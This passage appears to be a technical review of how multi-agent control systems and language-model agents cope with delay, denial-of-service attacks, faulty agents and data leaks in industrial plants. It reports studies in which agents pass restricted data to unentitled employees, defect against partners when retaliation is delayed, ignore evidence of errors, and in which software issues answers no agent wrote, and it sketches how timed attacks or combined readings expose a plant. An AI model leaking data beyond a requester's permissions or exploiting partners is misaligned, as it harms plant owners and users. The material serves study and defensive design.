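
Adding links without adjusting the gain can destabilize a system. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe a formation of vehicles that respond with a delay. Each vehicle's controller had reasonable safety margins by itself, but the formation became unstable when one vehicle also started to use its position relative to another. The extra information was correct, and the instability came only from how the vehicles responded to it.

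Engineers can choose a safe gain without knowing the layout. Cepeda-Gomez (2018), in *The Most Exigent Eigenvalue*, points out that the largest eigenvalue of a network with n agents is never more than n. Six agents with a gain of 1 will therefore agree in any connected layout if the delay is below π/12, or about 0.26. The paper itself deals with agents that have momentum, such as vehicles, whose delay limit is also set by the largest eigenvalue but with a different formula.

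The guarantees become much weaker when the delay on each link varies independently, which is common in a real plant. The formulas that Bliman and Ferrari-Trecate derived for this case guarantee agreement only for delays up to 0.028 time units in the ring of six and 0.033 in the complete network. These limits are conservative, and a group may well agree despite longer delays, but the higher limits in the table no longer guarantee agreement.

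Occasional lost messages are less of a problem in theory. According to a 2003 result that Olfati-Saber and colleagues recount, agents will agree if the links that work at some point during each period would together connect the whole group, even if the network is not connected at every moment. The agreed value lies between the lowest and highest starting values, but it may not be the average, and calculating it requires knowing which messages were lost. The result assumes that the messages that arrive are on time.

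### Attacks limited by frequency and duration

Many studies of unreliable networks assume that messages are lost at random. De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, object that this assumption does not describe an intelligent attacker. An attacker who can block 5% of a plant's messages could concentrate the blocking in the minutes after a valve has stuck.

De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, therefore make no assumption about the attacker's strategy and limit only how often attacks start and how long they last in total. The model has one process and one controller, connected by a network. During an attack, neither measurements nor commands get through, and the equipment keeps following the last command it received. In any period of length ℓ, the attacks have to satisfy two limits:

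number of attacks that start ≤ η + ℓ/τ_D

total time blocked ≤ κ + ℓ/T

The process remains stable if

1/T + Δ*/τ_D < ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₂)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **1/T** is the share of time that attacks block in the long run.
- **τ_D** is the average time between the starts of two attacks.
- **Δ\*** is the longest time between the controller's attempts to communicate during an attack. When the attack ends, the process may have to run on an old command for this much longer.
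- **ω₁** is the rate at which the process's error is certain to shrink while communication works. The error here is a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target.
- **ω₂** is an upper limit on how fast the error can grow while communication is blocked.
- **η** and **κ** allow for bursts of attacks. They can have any fixed value without affecting stability, but larger bursts can cause larger swings.

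The condition ensures that the error shrinks more than it grows. Let f be the share of time the process runs on outdated commands, including the wait after each attack. The error grows at a rate of at most ω₂ during that share and shrinks at a rate of at least ω₁ during the rest, so it shrinks overall if ω₂f < ω₁(1 − f). Solving for f gives the right-hand side of the condition. For instance, if the error can grow four times as fast as it shrinks, f has to stay below one fifth.

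De Persis and Tesi apply the condition to a process that moves away from its target when it is not controlled. The right-hand side is 0.032 with a standard controller and 0.097 with a different one, so engineers can triple the guaranteed tolerance without changing the network. The table covers the second controller under three possible attacks, assuming a communication attempt every 0.1 seconds.

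| Attack | 1/T | Δ*/τ_D | Sum | Below 0.097? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds in every 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 2 seconds in every 10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | No |
| 0.05 seconds in every 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | No |

The first and third attacks block the same share of time, but the third uses many short bursts, each of which can make the controller wait up to an extra 0.1 seconds. If the controller retried every 0.01 seconds during an attack, the third sum would fall to 0.06, and the process would be safe again. Operators who record only the percentage of lost messages could not tell these two attacks apart.

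A "no" in the table means the theorem does not guarantee stability, but the process may still be stable. In a simulation with the second controller, De Persis and Tesi blocked communication for about 42% of the time, more than four times the guaranteed share, and the process stayed under control. They explain that their estimate of the error's growth is cautious and that the theorem has to cover every kind of attack. But the simulated attack was random, so the simulation does not show what a well-timed attack of the same length would do.

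The result also depends on what the equipment does during an attack. In *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, Feng and Tesi (2016) designed controllers that predict the state of the process, aiming to maximise the attacks the system can withstand.

Stability in this sense only means that the error does not grow without limit. A heated tank with a constant flow of steam usually settles at some temperature by itself, so it may never become unstable, but that temperature can still ruin the batch.

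### Attacks on a group of agents

Senejohnny, Tesi and De Persis (2015), in *Self-triggered Coordination over a Shared Network under Denial-of-Service*, apply the same model to a group of agents that have to agree on a number. Each agent asks its neighbours for their values from time to time and then moves its own value up or down at a fixed speed, or leaves it alone. If an attack blocks its request, it stops moving and tries again shortly afterwards. The group reaches approximate agreement in a finite time if

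1/τ_d + Δ*/τ_f < 1

where 1/τ_d is the share of time blocked, τ_f is the average time between attacks and Δ* is again the longest wait between attempts.

The right-hand side is now 1 because agents that stop do not drift further apart. If attacks block communication for 8 seconds in every 10 and the agents try to communicate every 0.1 seconds, the sum is 0.81, so the agents will still agree, though slowly. The unstable process above had no such guarantee even when attacks blocked communication for only 2 seconds in every 10. The agents must be able to notice that communication is blocked, for example because a message receives no acknowledgement.

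Machines that affect one another physically, such as linked tanks, may not be able to wait like this. *Towards Stabilization of Distributed Systems under Denial-of-Service* (Feng, Tesi and De Persis, 2017) studies N such machines that take turns on one communication channel. After an attack, every machine has fresh data only after a full round, so Δ* becomes N times the length of one turn. With six machines and turns of 0.1 seconds, Δ* is 0.6 seconds. If the limit were again 0.097, even the mildest attack in the table would now exceed it, with a sum of 0.11.

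In *Stability of consensus-based distributed estimation under denial of service*, Battistelli, Chisci and colleagues apply the same limits on attack frequency and duration to networks of sensors that jointly estimate the state of a process. They too find that the attacks such a network can withstand depend on how often it transmits.

### Agreement when one agent may have crashed

Some decisions have no middle value, such as whether to shut down a production line. In 1985, the computer scientists Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that agents will agree on such a decision if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one agent may crash. The other agents cannot tell a crashed agent from a slow one, so they may wait forever or go ahead without a message that turns out to matter. The results on averaging still hold because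 they only require agents to get closer and closer to a common value, not to make a final decision. In practice, systems avoid the problem by assuming a maximum delay or by including random choices, which make an endless wait extremely unlikely.

### What carries over to language-model agents

The formulas above do not apply directly to language-model agents, first because the theory assumes linear behaviour, in which twice the difference produces twice the correction. A language model may respond to a 10 °C difference just as it would to one of 5 °C, or ask a question instead. It may also respond differently the next time. Without a fixed response, neither a gain nor an eigenvalue can be calculated.

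The theory also requires agents' states to be numbers. Two conflicting repair plans cannot be averaged, and they have no extreme values to trim as protection against malicious members of the group.

Finally, the delay must have a known maximum, which a language model's response time lacks. Feng and colleagues even assume that transmission and computation take no time, which is reasonable for a controller that multiplies a few numbers but not for a language-model agent.

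Researchers have begun to replace the exact model of the process with recorded data, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven control of network systems*, found only two studies that deal with communication delay in this way. Both assume that the delay is constant and known during data collection.

The most direct way to keep the guarantees is to let ordinary software do the averaging. A language model could decide which pumps should share the load, while their controllers match speeds with a fixed gain. The delay limit then applies to the controllers as before, as long as the model does not keep changing which pumps are in the group.

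The theory is still useful when language models exchange corrections themselves, because overreacting to old information is harmful whether or not the response is linear. The older an agent's information, the smaller its changes should be, and it should see the effect of one change before making another. For a ring of simple controllers, a 30-second delay would limit the safe gain to 0.013 per second. The limit for language-model agents is unknown, but engineers who connect them through a central orchestrator should expect the system to tolerate less delay than a ring would.

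If the delay has no maximum, a deadline can serve instead, because the system then treats a late answer as lost. The time an agent spends reasoning past its deadline counts as blocked time, as if someone had jammed the network.

Retries need care because slow ones prolong the effect of a network interruption. If an attacker interrupts the network for one second every minute, a controller that retries every 0.1 seconds loses less than 2% of its time. An agent that has to repeat a 30-second turn of reasoning after each interruption can lose about half. Software can avoid most of this loss by storing the finished answer and resending it without calling the model again, but it should first check that the answer is still recent enough to use.

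## Delay, message loss and failed agents in experiments on language-model agents

The formulas of control theory do not cover language-model agents, so researchers test these agents by deliberately disrupting part of the system, such as a message or an agent, and comparing the result with an undisturbed run. They measure resilience, which is how much of its performance a group keeps during a disruption and how much it regains afterwards. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) showed in *MA-Mesh* that resilience differs from accuracy under normal conditions. They terminated agents at random while the agents wrote programs with graphical interfaces, and all the systems used GPT-4.1 mini.

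| System | Accuracy, no faults | Accuracy, agents terminated at random |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.0% | 0% |
| AgentVerse | 66.5% | 32.9% |
| MetaGPT | 70.5% | 7.4% |
| EvoMAC | 72.8% | 48.0% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% |

Without faults, the best and worst systems differed by less than ten points. MetaGPT beat AgentVerse under normal conditions but was less than a quarter as accurate once agents began to disappear.

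MA-Mesh attaches a monitor to each agent and appoints a replacement if the agent misses a time limit or its peers keep rejecting its work. The design assumes that the monitors and the program that appoints replacements never fail.

Only the Siemens comparison of agent arrangements used an industrial task, and it ran in simulation. The other experiments in this section used programming, web and office tasks, exam questions or games. Their percentages do not predict failure rates in a plant, but the reasons one group of agents coped better than another may apply there.

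### Lost, late and damaged messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran language-model agents more than 29,000 times to study faults in the messages between them. They sorted the faults and their effects into 29 categories:

- Twenty describe where a disturbance starts, from interference on a cable to a lost packet or a broken connection.
- Seven describe what the receiving agent gets. A message may be late, missing, incomplete or unreadable, repeated, out of order or out of date, changed in meaning, or in the wrong format.
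- Two describe the consequence for the group. Either the work itself breaks down, for example because a delegated job never starts, or the agents carry on with a wrong belief or plan.

A network fault often reaches the agents in a different form or not at all. Of 3,600 runs with a fault in the underlying network, 36% showed none of the symptoms the researchers tracked. A fixed delay led to a late message in 58% of cases and a timeout in 42%. Damaged packets never led an agent to accept damaged content, presumably because ordinary network software discards them and resends the data. Plant operators who only count lost packets would therefore learn little about what their agents received.

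The main experiment put faults directly into the agents' messages. The researchers distinguished four points in a workflow, which the heated tank can illustrate:

- **I1, task dispatch.** A controller gives the first agent its task. The researchers left this point alone, because without the task no collaboration would begin.
- **I2, action request.** One agent asks another to check the tank's temperature.
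- **I3, observation.** The reading comes back from the plant.
- **I4, evidence handoff.** The agent that took the reading reports it to the agent that checks it or decides on a new target.

The 100 tasks came from an online shop, a site's administration pages, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. Each task ran with three models and three layouts, both without a fault and with each of six faults, and every combination ran three times. One fault removed the request at I2. The other five affected the handoff at I4, where the evidence went missing, missed its deadline, arrived incomplete, arrived with its meaning changed or was replaced by an outdated message.

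The scheduled faults reached their target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs ended in task failure. This is the failure rate after a fault has hit an important message, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary network would cause such a fault. It also includes tasks that the agents would have failed anyway. Excluding those tasks hardly changes the rate for two of the layouts, which failed 96.5% to 97.2% of the tasks they had completed without a fault. The third layout failed 36.8% to 61.6% of such tasks, depending on the model.

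### Failures without a warning

In a silent failure, the agents carry on after the fault without any immediate sign of trouble. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, and this share varied widely by type of fault.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Incomplete evidence | 76.2% |
| Evidence with a changed meaning | 26.3% |
| Outdated evidence | 10.0% |
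| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost evidence, or evidence past its deadline | 0% |

An incomplete message can be harder for software to detect than a missing one because it can look normal. In one forum task, the evidence arrived without three required fields, and the verifying agent accepted it. The final answer happened to be correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence no longer supported the answer. This strict standard probably raises the failure rate for incomplete messages, but a plant might still want to apply it. For example, a report that a tank is at 78 °C is dangerous if it has lost the note that the sensor is out for calibration.

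Agents often fail to act on warning signs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The exact shares are uncertain because Claude annotated the runs and had high confidence in well under half of its annotations.

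A simple text search in the same study also found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In a plant, such software could issue a false report when an agent is lost.

### A second route for the evidence

Zhou and colleagues compared three layouts. In the sequential one, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a deciding agent. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor instructs a worker and receives its evidence. The layout they call flat is the sequential one with an extra link that carries the evidence directly from the worker to the deciding agent. When faults were present, the agents completed 3.3% of tasks in the sequential layout, 3.2% in the hierarchical one and 53.0% in the flat one.

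The extra link explains the difference. When the evidence went missing at the handoff, the flat layout's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential layout's. The flat layout succeeded in 584 runs where the sequential layout failed, and the reverse never happened. When the fault changed the meaning of the evidence, the flat layout's lead was about 42 points. But when the fault affected the request or the observation, the layouts differed by less than one point, because the worker had no good evidence to send along either route.

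The 53.0% figure therefore depends on where the researchers put the faults. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected the handoff, which the extra link bypasses. If most faults in a plant affected requests or sensor readings instead, the flat layout would have almost no advantage.

Changing the model helped far less than changing the layout. Across the 1,408 cases shared by all models and layouts, switching to the flat layout turned between 19.3% and 27.0% of failures into successes, while switching models did so for between 0.2% and 4.5%. The three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, were not the strongest available. A stronger model might notice missing evidence more often, but it could not use that evidence without some way to ask for it again.

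The agents can also recover if they get another chance to observe. The table shows the DeepSeek model's success rates on site-administration tasks when a message was lost.

| Layout | Lost request (I2) | Lost observation (I3) | Lost evidence (I4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks, the worker kept opening pages until it had what it needed. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with a lost observation, 82 received a later table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. Evidence lost at the handoff was not replaced, because the worker had already stopped looking. Similarly, if an agent reads a tank's temperature every minute, a later reading can make up for a lost one, but nothing makes up for losing its only report to the agent that sets the target.

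A second route does little to reduce silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. They made up about half of the failures that remained in the flat layout.

In a further 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of repair. Resending lost requests and ignoring duplicates fixed 67.9% of 106 failures. Checking the evidence and fetching it again if something was missing fixed the other 32.1%. Forwarding a second copy of altered evidence did not help because the copy contained the same error. Fetching also failed when the fault affected the newly fetched evidence. None of 18 sequential runs then recovered, while all 18 flat runs succeeded until the fault reached both routes.

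The effect of a fault depends on the task for simpler agents, too. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tested scripted agents, without language models, in small grid worlds. When 80% of messages were lost, the share of navigation targets reached fell from 96.7% to 10.0%, because the agents learned their destinations only from messages. The same loss did not affect a group that pooled its sightings of objects, but outdated messages filled the pooled map with objects that were not there, and the detection score fell from 95.8 to 14.0.

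### Delay between two self-interested agents

Delay can also change what agents choose to do. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, a University of Tokyo study, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Every second, each agent could cooperate or defect. They earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while an agent that defected against a cooperating partner earned 5. A choice took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds.

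The researchers ran ten trials at each delay, with GPT-5 mini and with Claude Sonnet 4, and measured the last 20 seconds of each trial. Mutual cooperation was most common without any delay, fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20, forming a U-shaped curve. One agent exploited the other more often as cooperation fell and less often as it recovered, while the rate of mutual defection barely changed.

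Nishimoto and colleagues explain the U shape by two effects. Delay postpones retaliation, which makes defection more tempting. With a 5-second delay, one agent took the lack of a response as a sign of its partner's patience and defected. The agents also mostly copied each other's last move, so a long delay slows the chain of retaliation and counter-retaliation. A simple program that usually copies its partner, and otherwise defects more often as the delay grows, produced the same U shape.

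The recovery at long delays may be partly due to the short trials. With a 20-second delay, a defection takes 20 seconds to register and the partner's response takes another 20, so a 60-second trial has room for only one such exchange. Both agents were also assigned the same very agreeable, careless and anxious personality. Agents with other personalities might behave differently.

The result may not apply to a plant whose agents all work toward one owner's goal. The researchers told each agent only to maximise its own reward, and the game rewarded it for exploiting the other. An assembly agent gains nothing by cheating the inspection agent if both are working to deliver the same order. For them, the problem with a late message is that its information is outdated, which is also the reason for the delay limit for averaging controllers.

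The experiment is more relevant where agents have different owners, such as a factory and the haulage company that collects its products, or solar installations competing for capacity on the same power line. A single owner could also create the conflict by accident, by scoring each station's agent on that station's own output.

### People and models sharing a resource

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) used another game to test whether groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents could protect a shared resource. The players picked apples from six trees. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain, and a tree disappears for good once someone picks its last apple. One player in every game was a program that always overharvested. The researchers also removed apples at random one, two or three times per game. Each apple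 had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed, depending on the scenario, which made nine scenarios in total.

The researchers tracked how many apples and trees remained, how equally the players ate and how long each player went between apples. For each measure, they compared the disrupted game with an undisturbed one, first from the shock to the lowest point and then from there to the end. The combined score is 1 if the group did as well as in the undisturbed game.

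People scored higher than the GPT-4 agents, and their scores stayed fairly stable as the shocks grew worse. Communication helped people only slightly. Agents that could not communicate scored much lower in the harder scenarios. Communication helped the agents considerably, but they still scored below people, and the worst combinations of shocks still lowered their scores sharply. Both groups mostly shared observations and rarely made agreements.

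The agents used up the shared apples before step 250, so only people went on to a harder version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. In that version, they kept about 60% of the trees. With communication, their score stayed above 0.79 in all nine scenarios.

All four groups shared one baseline, so the score partly reflects how well a group looked after the trees without any shock. The agents' low scores may be due as much to overharvesting as to poor recovery. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that a group can fail to recover because it has already used up its reserves. Stations that draw on one steam supply could have the same problem.

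### Designing a layout for random failures

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, tried to design resilient groups in advance. In their experiments, agents answer a question, see some of the others' answers, revise their own and finally vote. A failure means that an agent gives a random answer, which happens with probability p in each round. If F(p) is the group's accuracy at that failure rate, its resilience is

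R = (average of F(p) for p from 0 to 1) / F(0)

A group unaffected by failures would score 1, and one whose accuracy fell linearly to zero would score 0.5. Dividing by F(0) separates resilience from normal accuracy, so an inaccurate group can still score well. One example group chose a valid chess move only 40.6% of the time without failures, but had a resilience of 0.812.

Testing one layout can take hours, so they trained a small network that predicted with 86% accuracy whether a group would answer a question correctly. They then trained a language model to propose layouts that scored highly on this predictor. In a second step, another model rewrote each agent's instructions using cases in which that agent's neighbours had corrected or misled it. The table shows resilience on hard mathematics problems.

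| Agents | Links | ResMAS | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.813 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.806 | 0.786 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.849 | 0.841 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.853 | 0.846 |

ResMAS also performed best on exam questions and chess moves, though often by a small margin. Doubling the number of agents helped more than adding links. With ten agents, tripling the number of links did not improve results on the mathematics problems.

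In the case the researchers describe in detail, ResMAS gave all ten agents the same number of links. A competing method, G-Designer, linked several agents to one central agent, left others isolated and scored only 0.490. Much of that gap probably comes from the instructions, which G-Designer did not adapt, since the method that scored 0.785 used a random layout with better instructions.

Random answers are also easy to outvote because they rarely agree with one another. A malicious agent would choose its answers more carefully, and agents that share a faulty sensor would all make the same mistake.

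### Agents that get worse without stopping

In a gray failure, an agent still answers promptly and in the right format but does its work badly. Damaged memory, a broken tool or a change at the model provider can cause this. A watchdog timer would not detect it, because the agent keeps responding on time.

*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a quick check on each piece of work and a slower check on each agent. A neighbouring agent with the relevant skill scores every piece of work before it is used. If the score is low or uncertain, two reviewers discuss the work and may replace it. The system also compares each agent's recent scores with those of its peers on the same type of task. An agent that stays well below its peers stops receiving ordinary work, but it gets occasional test jobs and can return once its scores recover.

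The main test had six agents, three for each of two skills, and every task needed both skills. After 252 tasks, the researchers replaced the model behind two of the agents with a very small one and ran another 252 tasks. The tasks came from three sets of reasoning, mathematics and exam questions.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens per task, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
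| Symphony (several plans and a vote) | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| Self-Anchored Consensus (agents score answers) | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS (work goes to agents with a good reputation) | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet (work follows past results) | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen (one central manager) | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

MeshHeal improves on Symphony more in token use than in accuracy. In a longer test, in which two agents failed and recovered at different times, MeshHeal's accuracy after the first failure was 81.2% and Symphony's was 80.6%, but MeshHeal used less than half as many tokens. AutoGen's collapse is a worst case, because one of the two degraded agents was its manager.

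MeshHeal took an average of 8 tasks to isolate one agent and 12 to isolate the other. After their models were back to normal, the agents needed about 45 more tasks to return to ordinary work. On a production line where each task takes three minutes, isolation would take 24 to 37 minutes and the return to ordinary work more than two hours. The reviews partly protect the work in the meantime. In a separate check, the replacement step corrected 15 of 32 wrong answers and spoiled one of 32 right ones.

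The method also worked in networks of up to 576 agents, where it isolated all 192 degraded ones even though each agent communicated with only a few neighbours. But it relies on comparison with healthy peers, so no agent would stand out if a provider's update made them all worse at once.

### Why the studies favour different layouts

The hierarchical layout came last in *When Messages Go Wrong* but first in an earlier study. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each group insert errors into its work. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical groups, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. They used old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but the models' age does not explain the different ranking.

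The two studies use "hierarchical" and "flat" for different designs. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical groups, several agents work on the same problem and a higher-level agent, such as a judge, compares their answers. In the later study's hierarchical design, the supervisor receives one report from a single worker. In Huang and colleagues' flat groups, the agents, sometimes only two, talk to each other, whereas the later study's flat layout is a chain with a bypass.

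| Study | Tasks | Fault | More resilient | Less resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Messages Go Wrong* | Web, programming, office | Mostly lost or altered evidence | Chain with a bypass | Plain chain; supervisor with one worker |
| Huang and colleagues | Programming, mathematics, translation, text evaluation | One agent inserts errors | Several workers under a judge | Chain |
| *ResMAS* | Mathematics, exam questions, chess | Random answers | Evenly connected group | Group around a central agent |
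| *MeshHeal* | Reasoning, mathematics, exam questions | Two agents do poor work | Peers that review and reroute | Central manager, itself degraded |
| Köhle and colleagues | Simulated factory | Conveyor reports moves that never happen | Orchestrator | Single agent; peers |

In the first two studies, the more resilient layout gives the final agent a second version of the information that the fault damaged. In *ResMAS* and *MeshHeal*, it prevents any single agent's failure from spoiling the whole result. A central orchestrator did well in the Siemens factory, where the conveyor had failed but the orchestrator itself was healthy. The peers could not replan the whole route around the broken belt, and the single agent could see all of it but also had to handle every other job in the factory. A degraded orchestrator would probably have done as badly as AutoGen's manager.

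Engineers choosing a layout can therefore start with the faults they expect and trace where each important decision gets its evidence. A second route for that evidence helps only if the same fault cannot block both routes. If two agents report separately through one MQTT broker, a broker failure stops both reports. A delivery agent that can also read the inspection result directly from the inspection module's OPC UA server can still get it when the broker fails.

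## Confidentiality: what agents reveal about a plant

A plant can lose valuable information that contains no personal data, such as a recipe that a competitor could use or a network diagram that an attacker could use to plan a break-in. Privacy software that looks for names, addresses and account numbers would miss both.

### Lasting drawings and short-lived readings

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish two kinds of plant data. Engineering configuration data includes network diagrams, equipment lists, logic diagrams, operating sequences and safety information. It stays valuable for years because plants rarely replace their pipes and controllers. Process readings, such as temperatures, pressures and flow rates, usually matter only briefly. But the agencies warn that a model trained on such readings may retain them in statistical form even after the original file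 is deleted. Prompts create this risk when someone stores them and later trains a model on them, since a model does not learn from a prompt just by answering it.

The agents that seem least dangerous may handle the most valuable data. An agent that writes PLC code before production starts cannot stop a running machine, but it needs the logic diagrams and safety limits, whereas an agent that monitors one pump receives only that pump's readings.

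Readings that reveal little on their own can still reveal a lot in combination. Suppose an outsider obtains the temperature and level of the heated tank and the vibration of its pump. In every batch, the temperature stays at 60 °C for 40 minutes and then at 80 °C for 90 minutes. These temperatures and times are a large part of the recipe. The level drops by 2.5 metres whenever the tank empties. If a supplier's brochure gives the tank's base as 2 square metres, each batch is 5 cubic metres, and four batches a day make 20 cubic metres. The vibration rises for six weeks, the tank stands cold for a day, and the vibration then returns to normal. After seeing this twice, the outsider can guess the next maintenance day.

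Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, measured a similar effect in office work. They gave research agents 1,001 questions, most of which required both private company documents and web searches. A second model, the observer, saw only the searches and tried to work out what the documents said. When the agent was a small Qwen model, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. In one example, the agent searched for a grocer's growth in online traffic and then for something else that involved the figure 15%. Together, the searches revealed that the traffic had grown by 15%. In one part of the test, the observer also received the private questions, which made its task easier because it only had to find the answers.

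### Four leak routes

Encrypting network traffic prevents an eavesdropper from reading messages in transit, but the computers at both ends can still read them. The eavesdropper can also see when messages are sent and roughly how long they are, which may be enough to tell when a batch starts.

The most obvious way an agent reveals plant data is through its prompts to an outside model provider. The provider receives the agent's whole context, including the plant's current state. Encryption hides a prompt from the internet operator, but the provider normally has to decrypt it to run the model. The contract determines how long the provider keeps the prompt and whether it trains on it. CISA and ASD's ACSC also point out that the law may require a foreign company to obey its own government against a customer's interests.

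Logs and agent memory keep copies of messages after delivery, when encryption in transit no longer protects them. Encrypting the disk helps if the disk is stolen, but not if an intruder takes over an account that can read the log. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. It found that the agents' shared memory contained sensitive data the task did not require in 46.7% of runs. A plant can't just stop logging, because investigators need the agents' messages to find out who asked for a command. The log therefore collects drawings, readings and schedules that the plant otherwise keeps in separate systems.

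An agent's answer to another agent can leak data even when every message reaches the right recipient. A maintenance agent may ask when a tank will next be free and receive the whole production schedule, with product names and quantities. Encryption does not prevent this, because the sender included the data in the message.

In *AgentLeak*, messages between agents contained unneeded sensitive data in 68.8% of runs, compared with 27.2% for final answers. A single agent working alone leaked such data in 43.2% of its final answers, so dividing the work reduced leaks in the answers but spread the data between agents. In tests without an attacker, a filter on the final answer cut leaks there from 48% to 1% but left the rate for internal messages at 31%. These figures count any unnecessary sharing, even between two agents with the same owner, so they do not show how often an outsider obtained data.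 The models are also old, and their rates for internal messages varied widely, from 28.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% with Mistral Large.

Internal sharing becomes a leak when an agent passes data to someone who has no right to it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this with ten models. An employee asked one agent for information, and that agent asked a specialist agent with access to restricted records. The specialist's instructions told it to trust its internal colleague and give complete answers. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted data reached an employee who was not entitled to it. The specialist could have asked what the employee was allowed to see, but it never did. In a further test with only one model, the researchers changed the software so that each request included the employee's permissions. None of the 20 runs leaked, and all 20 still produced an answer.

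The fourth route is the credentials that tool servers hold. The heated tank's MCP server needs a password or certificate to read the OPC UA server. Encryption protects the password in transit but not the stored copy. Anyone who steals that copy can open their own encrypted connection, which hides what they read from the plant's network monitor.

Such credentials often stay valid longer than the job requires. *CreepScope* (2026) replayed 12 fixed workflows under different permission schemes and counted one unit of exposure for each step a permission remained usable. In three schemes with lasting permissions, those the agent had finished using added an average of 13 units, while permissions that expired after each step added none. Full access added another 91 units for permissions the agent never needed. These numbers follow from the design of the workflows and do not estimate how often anyone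 would exploit the exposure.

### The Trust Paradox study

In October 2025, Xu, Qi and colleagues reported in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents reveal more to colleagues they trust. Each of their 1,488 conversations paired a custodian agent, which held secrets, with a seeker agent, which needed help with a task. The 19 scenarios took place in companies, on a deep-sea expedition and in a Mars colony. The researchers varied trust mainly through wording. For example, the custodian's instructions said that it did not trust an employee called Jay at all, or that it trusted him very much.

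The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the custodian revealed more than the minimum the task required. Under the strictest rule, any sensitive item counted as over-exposure, so the rates are upper limits. AgentScope, LangGraph and AutoGen are software frameworks that pass messages between agents.

| Model and framework | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
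| GPT, AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B, AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 26% | 46% | 47% |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 38% | 55% | 56% |

Over-exposure rose with trust in every row. The framework also mattered. At low trust, DeepSeek's rate was three times as high in AutoGen as in AgentScope. Xu and colleagues measure sensitivity to trust by the variance of the three rates and rank LangGraph as the most sensitive framework, with a variance of 0.030. That must be a mistake, because the rates they report give a variance of 0.009 for LangGraph and 0.027 for AgentScope.

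The rise is partly to be expected, because an instruction to trust someone is close to an instruction to share things with them. In one scenario, a warehouse full of gold is on fire and an employee needs the door code to save it. DeepSeek in AgentScope never over-exposed information at low trust and always did at the two higher levels. Many human managers would also reveal more to an employee they trusted.

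The study also claims that trust makes agents more successful at their tasks, which would make the result a paradox, but it offers no separate evidence for this. The success rates it quotes for Llama are identical to Llama's over-exposure rates. The agents had no tools, memory or network access, and none of the scenarios was industrial.

Xu and colleagues tested two countermeasures. One splits a secret among several custodians, so that a seeker needs answers from more than one. The other adds a guardian agent that checks each reply before it goes out. At high trust, splitting cut Llama's rate from 71% to 38% and DeepSeek's from 50% to 39%. With the guardian, the rates were 36% and 40%, respectively.

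At low trust, splitting raised over-exposure from 5% to 15% for Llama and from 12% to 21% for DeepSeek. The researchers attribute this to the extra messages between custodians, which their strict rule counts as slight exposure. Both methods also add turns and delay. The researchers call this overhead moderate but give no figures, so it is unclear whether an agent with a guardian would still meet a plant's deadlines.

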